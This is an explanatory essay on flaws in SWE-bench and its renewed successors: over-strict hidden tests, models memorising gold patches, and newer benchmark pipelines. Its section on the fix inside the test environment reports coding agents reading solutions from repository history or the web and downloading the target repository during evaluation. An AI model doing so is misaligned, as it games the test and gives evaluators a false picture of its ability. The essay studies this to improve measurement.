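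The original pull request resolved this issue and two others, and also made the function work for composite moduli (values of $p$ that are not prime), which is a much larger job. For example, $x^2\equiv 4 \pmod{15}$ has four roots, 2, 7, 8 and 13, and the usual way to find them is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combine the answers. The hidden tests are a valid check on the whole pull request, but they are unfair here because they cover all three issues while the task text includes only the one about the missing zero. OpenAI reports that models often made the fix described in the text correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

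### The line at 83.6%

The audit implies a rough ceiling for Verified:

$$0.594\times 138\approx 82,\qquad \frac{82}{500}=16.4\%,\qquad 100\%-16.4\%=83.6\%.$$

A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and passed all the others would score 83.6% (418 of 500). The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the flawed tasks looked like a good explanation for why scores had stalled.

The 82 flawed tasks can't explain all of GPT-5.2's failures. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, GPT-5.2 failed at most 51 flawed tasks. Since no model had scored above 80.9%, it must have failed at least 95 tasks in all, including at least 44 in which the audit had found no fault.

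A model that passes more than 418 tasks must have passed some that the auditors thought a model could hardly pass. A score that high, such as Claude Opus 5's 96.0%, may therefore partly reflect memorised or guessed details, so it is not clear evidence of skill at fixing bugs. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of creating `get_annotation` unprompted.

### How common the fault is in all 500 tasks

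The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so the figure can't be taken as the rate of faulty tasks in Verified as a whole. Wu and colleagues note that a sample chosen this way can show how tests go wrong, but that estimating how often they do requires a representative sample. The auditors didn't examine the other 362 tasks, so if they were right about the 82 they judged faulty, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

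*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides an estimate for the full set. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's issue and tests, but not the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of those that human reviewers had called over-strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

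Of the 500 tasks in Verified, it flagged 117, or 23%. The models rated 78 of these as mild cases, in which the tests accept only one of several valid outcomes. In django-16667, a date form field crashes if someone submits a very large year. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly the string `"0-0-0"`, which the issue never mentions. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

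The top 30 public entries resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. Hard tasks might be flagged for other reasons, so Aggarwal and Hu checked whether the failed patches were correct. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to add between 33 and 60 tasks to each entry's total. Some of that 61% are probably bad patches, because looser tests accept those too. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

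The 23% is well above the 5 to 10% of invalid tasks that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Much of the gap depends on how much a developer should infer from a project's conventions. Epoch AI observed that its figure would fall towards 5% if reviewers relied more on these conventions. Agents do seem to infer them. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged four supposedly sound tasks because of unstated details, such as the exact wording of an error message, yet nearly all the leading agents pass those tasks.

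The fault is even more common in tasks that people haven't screened. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a similar collection of tasks used to train agents. The audit set a stricter standard of proof, counting a suspected fault only if the auditing models could write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. Even so, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, had tests that rejected a fix the models considered correct. The auditors tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirements to the prompt without revealing the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit. Faults are also common in harder tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro needed repair or removal.

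### When both errors meet

On SWE-bench Verified, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the scores. Stricter tests by Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered the leading entries' scores by 14.56 points on average, while looser tests by Aggarwal and Hu raised them by 6.6 to 12 points. The two groups may not have used exactly the same 30 entries, and both corrections are probably too large. If both were accurate, together they would lower a typical score by 3 to 8 points but reverse the verdict on more than a fifth of the tasks.

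The errors affect some agents more than others. ByteDance's TRAE agent led at the end of 2025 with 78.8%, but under the stricter tests alone it dropped to 62.2% and fifth place. The runner-up, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, lost only 12 points and took the lead with 65.4%.

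## Have models already seen the answers?

Models have already seen the answers to some tasks. Researchers have got several models to reproduce SWE-bench solutions from memory, and some agents have found the solution inside the test environment while working on a task. It is much harder to estimate how many points this adds to a score, partly because three different advantages produce the same result, a passing patch.

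A model could get help in three ways with the username fix in Django, which changes `$` to `\Z` in two places. With task recall, the model saw that patch in training and reproduces it. With repository familiarity, it may never have seen the patch but knows Django well enough to go straight to the file with the username checks. With run-time leakage, the agent comes across the finished fix during the test, so it doesn't need to remember anything.

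If a model passes a task by recalling the fix, that isn't evidence that it could fix a new bug. Familiarity with Django helps with work on Django, but not with a company's private code. Leakage depends on how the operator sets up the test, so the operator can prevent it.

### Tasks from before and after 2023

When Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, they checked whether models were recalling answers from their training data. They compared scores on tasks from before 2023 with scores on tasks from 2023, using the oracle setting, where the prompt includes the files to edit. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer tasks. Only GPT-4 showed a marked gap, resolving 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but it was run on just a quarter of the benchmark. They concluded that models were unlikely to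 be cheating by reproducing a more recent version of the code.

Claude 2 failed about 95% of the tasks in both groups, so any effect of memorization would have been hard to see in its score. The comparison also needs tasks newer than the model's training data, and SWE-bench no longer has any for current models, because its tasks all date from before October 2023 and these models have trained on much later data. Copies of the benchmark, with gold patches and tests, have also been online since then, so a model may have trained on a task both in its original repository and as a labelled test item.

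Searching a model's training data would show whether it had seen the answers, but few developers publish that data. Zhou and colleagues searched the published data of StarCoder, an open model, and found 10.6% of the tasks in Verified and 8.7% of those in the full SWE-bench, as cited in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025). For most other models, researchers have to infer exposure from behaviour. One common method measures how predictable a text is to the model, but it requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which most commercial models don't provide, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026).

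### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue and the name of its repository, then asked which file needed changing. The models saw no code or list of files. An answer counted as correct if it named a file that the gold patch edits.

OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the tasks in Verified right. That figure means little by itself, since many issues mention a module or quote an error message that contains a path. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other sets of tasks, and also counted separately the issues that contain no file path or import statement. These are o3's results:

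| Tasks | Number | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Sample from the rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 55% | 47% |
| Eleven C# repositories | 75 | 30% | 18% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized particular tasks and also perform better on the 12 SWE-bench repositories. For o3, the age of an issue matters more than its repository. Its accuracy in the last column falls by 20 points from Verified to newer issues in the same projects, and by only 3 more points on issues from other projects, although these include widely used ones such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

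Some of those 20 points may come from clearer issue descriptions, because the annotators who built Verified removed vague issues. But the sample from the rest of SWE-bench wasn't filtered this way, and o3 still scored 13 points higher on it than on the newer issues. A model could also show this gap without recalling any tasks. If it learned how a project's files were arranged in 2020, it will do worse on issues about files that the developers have since added or moved.

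A second experiment came closer to the solutions. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each gold patch changes and asked the models to write them again from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then cut the code into overlapping runs of five tokens and measured how much of the model's version $\hat f$ also appears in a reference version $f$:

$$o(\hat f,f)=\frac{\text{five-token runs in }\hat f\text{ that match runs in }f}{\text{all five-token runs in }\hat f}$$

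For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap with the corrected function was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other Python projects. However, a fix usually leaves most of a function alone, so a model can score well by remembering the old, faulty code. The more telling quantity is the difference

$$\Delta=o(\hat f,f_{\text{fixed}})-o(\hat f,f_{\text{faulty}}),$$

which is positive if the model's version resembles the fixed function more than the faulty one. On Verified, the Claude models had positive differences of a few points and OpenAI's models smaller ones. On the newer issues, six of the eight models tested wrote something closer to the faulty version. This fits with models having seen the old fixes and not the new ones, but the differences are small.

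Given only the lines above a change, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage from the gold patch exactly for 31.6% of the tasks in Verified, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 12.1%. Liang and colleagues take this as direct evidence of memorisation. But they report no comparable figure for newer tasks, and a good programmer could guess some one-line changes from the code just above them.

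Prathifkumar and colleagues made the file test stricter in December 2025 by requiring the model to name every file that the fix changes. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 did so for 65% of Verified, but for only 12.2% of issues from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs from popular projects. This roughly fivefold gap is partly due to the scoring, because most fixes in SWE-bench touch one file, and naming every file is harder if BeetleBox fixes touch more. When one correct file was enough, the gap shrank to 72.8% against 43%. With a list of the project's files in the prompt, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on 109 issues from January 2025 (87.2%) than on Verified (83.6%). The results still suggest some memorization, but they don't support the paper's claim that the task is logically impossible without memory.

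### Reciting the gold patch

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models had already seen the solutions themselves. For every task in Verified, it had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's label, text, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of each model, and could change that model's instructions or supply the opening words of its answer. After each turn, another model judged how much the answer revealed beyond what was in the questions. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for hints that GPT-5 might have given away, and staff read the examples it published.

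Gemini 3 Flash received only the label django-11099 (the username task) and a request to recite it. It returned the gold patch with the right file, both changed lines and the correct line numbers. The user who reported the bug had proposed `\A…\Z`, but in reciting the ticket Gemini misquoted this as `^…\Z`, the form that the developers eventually used. That form must have come from the actual fix, because it could not have been derived from the ticket.

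The other two examples are weaker than they look. GPT-5.2 was given a label and part of a sentence about a Django login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the two lines that the gold patch adds, which OpenAI calls an exact match, but put them at the top of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. With this patch, a website that identifies users by email address would reject valid logins.

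Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, and named the function they came from. The gold patch deletes those lines, so an agent would find them in the codebase anyway, and the model gained only the location of the change from memory.

OpenAI reported no overall rate, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives one from a similar experiment. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked its answers for details not yet in the prompt. For each model, they found clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of specific patch or test content on more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer to use because the 65% figure counts correctly naming a file as evidence, and a model that has read half an issue can sometimes infer the file. Running the same procedure on tasks too new for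 the models to have seen would show how often that happens, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

The best evidence that such knowledge can turn a failure into a pass is django-14725, a task GPT-5.2 solved. The hidden tests for this task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 and that the code it was given might predate the change. It then implemented the parameter.

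The parameter appears in Django's release notes, so GPT-5.2 could have learned it without seeing the pull request or the benchmark. A person who knew the later version of Django would have had the same advantage. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure in training, and this example shows how that can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

Some developers now try to correct for recall. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged problems from its main scores. *SWE Atlas* screened its own tasks by comparing passing patches with the gold patches, and found too little overlap for the passing patches to be word-for-word copies. That check would miss a case like django-14725, where the model wrote its own code and needed only a name from memory.

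### Renaming Django

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of a score depends on recognising the code. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, disguises a repository before the agent sees it, without changing how the program behaves. It works at four levels, which can be used separately or together.

At Level 1, a language model rewords the issue. A second model checks that the new wording keeps every requirement, and an engineer reviews the result.

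Level 2 renames the project's folders, files, classes, functions and variables. The system splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so if Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, `Query` also becomes `Ledger` in other names. It doesn't change Python's own vocabulary or the names of outside libraries. A translator between the agent and the computer shows the agent the new names and converts its actions back to the old ones, so the real repository doesn't change at this level.

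Level 3 randomly reorders functions and classes within their files, while keeping each definition after any others it needs to follow. Level 4 rewrites the code near the eventual fix without changing what it does, so the bug remains. To save computing time, both levels change only code that the gold patch involves.

After reordering or rewriting the code, Chen and colleagues ran the task's original tests on the disguised version. They kept it only if all pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which showed that the program still worked and still had its bug. Reviewers also compared 100 disguised tasks from each level with the originals. For grading, the system converts the agent's final files into a patch for the original repository and runs the usual tests there.

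The agents used mini-SWE-agent and worked on three differently disguised versions of every task. The scores below are averages for all 500 tasks in Verified:

| Version of the repository | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1, reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2, new names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Level 3, new order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
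| Level 4, rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The full disguise lowered these scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. Most of the drop came from the new names. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, so the models were not relying much on its exact wording.

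With all four levels in use, GPT-5.1 also took 62% more actions, GPT-5.4-mini 76% more and DeepSeek 116% more. The researchers broke down the extra actions for two of the models, and more than 80% were for finding and understanding code. In django-11999, for example, Django overwrites a display method that a user has written. In the original version, an agent recognised Django's terms, searched the right folder and found the fault within a few steps. It took 37 actions to produce a patch, but 217 to produce the same patch in the disguised version. DeepSeek explored the most in both conditions and lost the smallest share of its passes, about 8%, compared with about 24% for GPT-5.4-mini.

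### What the disguise can separate

If the disguise simply made tasks harder, scores would also fall on tasks that no model could remember. Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 issues from March 2026, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. It took 8% more actions with the disguise, compared with 76% more on Verified. This supports their view that the drop in scores on Verified comes from familiarity.

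However, the control is small, with only one model and 110 issues. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would mean four or five fewer passes, and chance could hide a difference of that size.

Names also help someone who has never seen the project. A newcomer to Django can guess that a `QuerySet` relates to database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` would suggest accounting. Some of the loss at Level 2 could therefore come from misleading names. Another result from the same paper adds to this suspicion. GPT-5.4-mini's answers to questions about three other projects, Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, also got worse when the code was disguised, and the new names again caused most of the loss. Chen and colleagues see this as more evidence of familiarity, but misleading names could also explain it.

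The experiment also can't separate recall of a specific task from familiarity with the repository. New names make it harder both to remember a particular patch and to use general knowledge of Django, and either effect would lower the score. The experiment may also underestimate the effect of memory, because a model could still recognise an algorithm under different names. It does show that several points of a Verified score can depend on how the repository looks, even when the bug and the tests stay the same. A team working on unfamiliar private code can probably expect results closer to the lower scores. The models in this experiment scored between 45% and 73% on the original tasks, so the loss for models that score above 90% is unknown.

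### The fix inside the test environment

A task is supposed to show the agent a project as it stood before the fix. Some containers set the visible files back to that point but kept the repository's full history, including the later commit with the solution. Users reported the flaw on GitHub in 2025, first in SWE-bench and then in SWE-bench Pro, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. An agent with internet access could also look up the merged pull request on GitHub.

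Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reviewed agents' runs on SWE-bench Pro in 2026. As VentureBeat reported, it gave the verdict "CHEATED" to passes in which the agent had read the answer instead of working it out. A conference talk by Shi, which AI Engineer (2026) summarises, gave rates for attempts to recover a solution from the history:

| Model or family | Runs with a reported attempt |
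|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% |
| Gemini models | about 1% on average |
| GPT models | none observed |

Shi gave no exact run counts, and an attempt may fail or leave the result unchanged. Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 gained very little, despite having the highest rate in the table. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran SWE-bench Pro for the coding-tool company Cursor with the history removed and the web blocked. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while the newer Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has its own benchmark to promote, but its model did worst in this comparison.

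Jain also had an agent read all 731 of Opus 4.8's runs from the unrestricted test. Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the repository's history in 9%, so blocking only the history would have left the more common source available. One coding agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and couldn't, because the copy of the program installed in the container already included the fix. It inferred that the bug was old and went looking for the published fix.

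A model that looks up an answer doesn't necessarily need it. Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all the tasks. Removing access lowered its score by 14.1 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them.

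The SWE-bench team has since removed later history from its containers, with further clean-up in early 2026. Jain's tests used older copies that still had it. When Epoch AI runs Verified, it deletes all history from after the issue was filed and blocks network access. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a copy of that benchmark in which the agent sees a single starting commit and cannot reach GitHub. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around these measures.

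The revised SWE-bench Pro also has a clean history, and its standard set-up lets the agent connect only to the model that drives it. In a test without that restriction, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 it downloaded the repository it was supposed to repair.

Older scores remain hard to correct. Jain reran SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual set but not Verified, and the gaps varied so much between models that subtracting the same amount from every score would be unfair. The repairs also can't rule out that models trained on the answers, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges, because the public fixes in the benchmark are older than the models tested. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 partly because it found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. By July, however, OpenAI considered about 30%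 of the tasks broken. Other benchmark makers try to avoid recall by using issues newer than the models, code that model developers are less likely to train on, or solutions that nobody has published.

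## Do constantly renewed tasks solve the problem of leaked answers?

Renewing the tasks solves part of the problem. If somebody filed an issue after a model came out, the model can't have learned the fix in training. But it may still know the project well, and an agent with internet access can look the fix up. Renewed benchmarks also have other weaknesses. Programs rather than people do most of the task selection, the batches are small, and one month's tasks may be much easier than the next month's.

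### Issues newer than the model

Write $t_i$ for the date on which someone filed issue $i$, and $r_m$ for the release date of model $m$. Task recall can't raise the model's score if the score covers only the tasks in

$$D_m=\{i: t_i>r_m\}.$$

A model's release date is a cautious cutoff, because its training data ends some time earlier. Issues from the months in between are also safe, but outsiders have to trust the developer's word on when the data ends. Comparing two models requires tasks newer than both, and none exist on the day a new model is released. Benchmark makers therefore have to keep producing new tasks quickly.

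Setting up the environment is the slow part of making a new task. To grade a patch, someone has to install the project as it stood on a particular day, with the right version of Python and of every library, and find the command that runs its tests. This took more than 200 hours for SWE-Gym, according to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025). Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, took 68 expert annotators about a year.

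Language models can now do much of this work. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four cooperating agents to build environments for 671 issues. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agents produced 269 valid tasks at $0.045 each. The other 60% of the issues yielded no valid task, so a benchmark made this way over-represents projects that are easy to install automatically.

### SWE-bench-Live

To build Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues started with 8,577 Python projects that had more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They filtered these by activity, share of Python code and licence, which left 2,609. They then used an improved version of the original SWE-bench script to match issues to the pull requests that resolved them, and kept only issues filed since January 2024 whose pull requests changed tests.

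A system called RepoLaunch builds an environment for each task. A language model first picks out the files likely to contain installation instructions, then chooses a basic Docker image with a suitable Python version. In a container started from that image, an agent installs the project by running commands, reading the errors and trying again, and it may search the web. A second agent works out the test command and runs it. If tests fail, it sends the results back to the first agent. Once the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container for reuse.

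Old projects often list the libraries they need without version numbers. Python's installer then fetches the newest releases, which may not work with the old code. RepoLaunch redirects the installer to a server that offers only versions released by the date of the code.

Finally, the pipeline runs SWE-bench's check with and without the gold patch, but it repeats the check several times and drops any task whose results vary. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and a quarter of the tasks came from three of those (Conan, cfn-lint and Matplotlib). The median task has 1,865 pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project is much less likely to pass.

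By the later conference version of *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, the benchmark had grown to 1,890 tasks drawn from 223 repositories. In September 2025, the team announced on the SWE-bench-Live (2025) project page that it would add 50 tasks a month to the full set. Old tasks stay in the set. Two smaller subsets are frozen to keep comparisons fair and costs down. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 that a language model selected in July 2025, according to the SWE-bench-Live notes. No human panel checked the tasks in this subset, unlike those in OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

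Like other fixed benchmarks, the frozen subsets become less reliable over time because newer models may have trained on the answers. Even the full set had this problem in late 2025, when the team posted results for Claude 4.5 and warned that the model might have seen the answers. Its training data ran to July 2025, and the latest tasks were from August.

### SWE-rebench

Nebius, a cloud-computing company based in Amsterdam, runs SWE-rebench. To build it, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that changed tests, modified between 1 and 15 files, and resolved a single issue, which left about 153,400 candidates. The single-issue requirement rules out the mismatch in sympy-18199.

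Here a language model reads the installation files and writes as many as three setup recipes, which a program then tries. If a recipe fails, the model revises it using the error messages. This produced a working environment for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. An agent working directly in the container sometimes did better but cost far more to run.

To judge task quality, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the labels that OpenAI's 93 programmers had given to SWE-bench tasks. On 413 examples set aside for checking, it matched the human label 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear, 81% on whether the fix would take more than an hour, and 67% on whether the tests were fair. On clarity, the model did no better than giving every issue the most common label, which would have scored 80% because 329 of the 413 issues had that label. On fairness, giving every task the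 most common label would have scored 56%, so the model learned something, but it still mislabeled about a third of the tasks.

The pipeline yielded 21,336 tasks, and Nebius chose 294 of them, from 169 repositories, for its first leaderboard. By June 2026 the leaderboard collection held 860 tasks in monthly sets (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). Visitors can choose a date range and see how models did on tasks from that period.

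Nebius runs all the tests itself. Each model uses the same simple scaffold and attempts every task five times. The main score is the average across attempts. A red highlight marks any result that includes tasks created before the model's release. Commercial agents such as Claude Code, which use their own scaffolds, appear in orange for reference.

On tasks from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 leads the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The Chinese open model GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored 62.8%. GPT-5.4 is dated March 5, after all of these tasks, so its result counts as possibly exposed under the leaderboard's rule. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a later batch of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May. WinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 solved more SWE-rebench tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and used fewer tokens.

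### More languages, and tasks for training

Most tasks from these pipelines are for training models rather than evaluating them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward when the tests pass. This method needs thousands of tasks.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, February 2026) extended the Nebius pipeline to 20 programming languages. An agent now works inside the container, but only once per repository, and the pipeline reuses its set-up for the project's other tasks. A language model writes a small program that converts each project's test output into a list of passes and failures. The pipeline runs the whole test suite, repeats each validation three times, and keeps a task only if three different language models all rate the issue text as adequate.

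SWE-Bench++, from December 2025, also generates tasks in several languages. According to Badertdinov and colleagues, its pipeline builds the environment, extracts the tests and then checks quality. Its makers released a public subset for evaluation. Microsoft has added a multilingual set and a Windows software set to its own benchmark, as *RepoLaunch* describes. The makers had to write a new agent for the Windows tasks because the three they were using couldn't run in Windows containers.

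| Collection | Tasks | Languages | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live, conference version | 1,890 | Python | Evaluation |
| SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang | 1,077 | Several | Evaluation |
| SWE-rebench leaderboard, June 2026 | 860 | Python | Evaluation |
| SWE-rebench, full 2025 collection | 21,336 | Python | Training |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 20 | Training |
| SWE-rebench V2, extra pull requests | More than 120,000 | Several | Training |

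*RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that the multilingual Microsoft tasks come from 431 repositories and three periods, the latest being July and August 2026. No user had filed an issue for the extra pull requests in the last row, so a language model wrote each task's text from the pull request's description and patch.

The 294 tasks of the first SWE-rebench leaderboard were also in the public collection of 21,336 tasks that Nebius offered for training, so anyone who trained a model on the whole collection also trained it on the test. Old monthly sets therefore lose their value for testing newer models, and the benchmark depends on a steady supply of new tasks.

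### Why scores are lower on new tasks

Models score lower on renewed benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with the agent OpenHands under the same settings, resolved 43.2% of the tasks in Verified and 19.25% of those in the renewed benchmark SWE-bench-Live. They suspect that agents had become too closely adapted to SWE-bench.

Leaked answers are only one possible reason for this gap. The median human fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench, and this agent did much worse on tasks that needed larger fixes. It resolved 48% of tasks where the fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% where the fix touched three or more files. Human reviewers had also removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified.

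Comparing scores by issue date is a cleaner test of task recall. This version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so it could have trained on fixes from early 2024 but on few, if any, from early 2025. If recall had helped much within SWE-bench-Live, the model's score should have fallen on the newest issues. Instead, it dipped slightly in late 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025. This doesn't rule out recall on Verified, whose tasks and solutions had been online as a labelled test set for much longer.

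Results from SWE-rebench also hint that part of the improvement on Verified may be specific to that benchmark. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 model scored 4.5 points higher on Verified than the December 2024 version (39.7% against 35.2%), but 0.6 points lower on SWE-rebench issues from March and April 2025. However, this is a single pair of models, and Nebius acknowledges that scores on its benchmark, SWE-rebench, may be lower partly because some tasks are badly described or impossible to solve.

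### What a new issue doesn't change

A model trained on a repository's code still has an advantage on new issues from that repository. On a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller and should have been easier. The researchers take this as a sign that agents are better suited to the repositories in SWE-bench.

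The evidence is thin, because the gap amounts to about nine of the 216 tasks, which chance could explain, and 210 of the 216 come from only four projects (Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray). The gap is, however, consistent with the small drop that Liang and colleagues found when o3 had to name files in other popular projects. In a control experiment on SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, Chen and colleagues found no loss from disguising the code, but they tested only one model.

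The makers have responded by drawing on more projects. SWE-rebench's 57 tasks from February 2026 come from 46 repositories, so no single project can dominate the score as Django does in Verified. But the projects are still public, and a model may have trained on earlier versions of any of them.

New tasks don't stop an agent from looking up the answer either. By the time a task enters the benchmark, its fix is on GitHub. Nebius turns off web search for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Junie, another coding agent, had no option to do this, so Nebius checked by hand that its runs did not rely on web searches beyond the task's own GitHub repository. But that repository contains the merged pull request, so the check doesn't rule out that Junie looked up the fix there.

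### Faults that automatic checks miss

Automatic validation can confirm that the gold patch passes the tests, but not that other correct patches would. Guo and colleagues compared their automatic check with human judgement and found that it should have rejected 8% of the tasks it accepted. In all of these cases, the tests could not start without the gold patch, often because they called a function that only the gold patch adds, the same fault that made pylint-4551 unfair.

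SWE-bench's original filter was meant to exclude such tasks, but SWE-bench-Live's rules, as Zhang and colleagues state them, are not. They count a test as fail-to-pass whether it failed or crashed with an error before the fix.

Nebius changed its tasks in February 2026 to deal with this. Where the tests call particular functions, the prompt can now include their names, their inputs and a short description. This is fairer and allows larger tasks, but it also reveals part of the design to the model. In V2, the three language-model judges assess only the clarity of the issue. Overly strict tests get a warning label, and users of the data decide whether to drop them.

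### Small batches on a moving scale

Each of the 57 tasks is worth 1.75 points. The top 20 entries for February are within 7.3 points of each other, or about four tasks. Chen and colleagues also object that renewed benchmarks are too small to cover the range of real issues.

Nebius's five runs per model measure how much a model's score varies across repeated attempts at the same tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reported error from this variation is only 0.66 points. The error from which 57 tasks were selected is about ten times as large, roughly 6 points. Nebius has since moved from monthly updates to larger batches, according to AI-Radar. Going from 57 tasks to 110 cuts the task-selection error by a little over a quarter.

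Scores from different months are not on one scale. The January figures below are mostly from AI-Radar (2026), and the February ones are from SWE-rebench:

| Model or agent | January 2026, 48 tasks | February 2026, 57 tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
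| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

These are the same models a month apart, so the jump must come mainly from the tasks and the rules. Nebius added function names to some prompts, removed a worked example from the prompt, and lifted a limit of 80 steps per task. The last two changes presumably didn't affect Claude Code, which uses its own scaffold, and it gained much less than Opus 4.6 did in the shared scaffold. That suggests the new rules helped raise scores, but the difference between the two gains is only about five tasks.

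The models' ranking also changed. In January, Nebius wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking substantially outperformed Kimi K2.5, but in February K2.5 was slightly ahead. Scores do not always rise, either. Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 57.6% on the December tasks to 52.5% on the February tasks.

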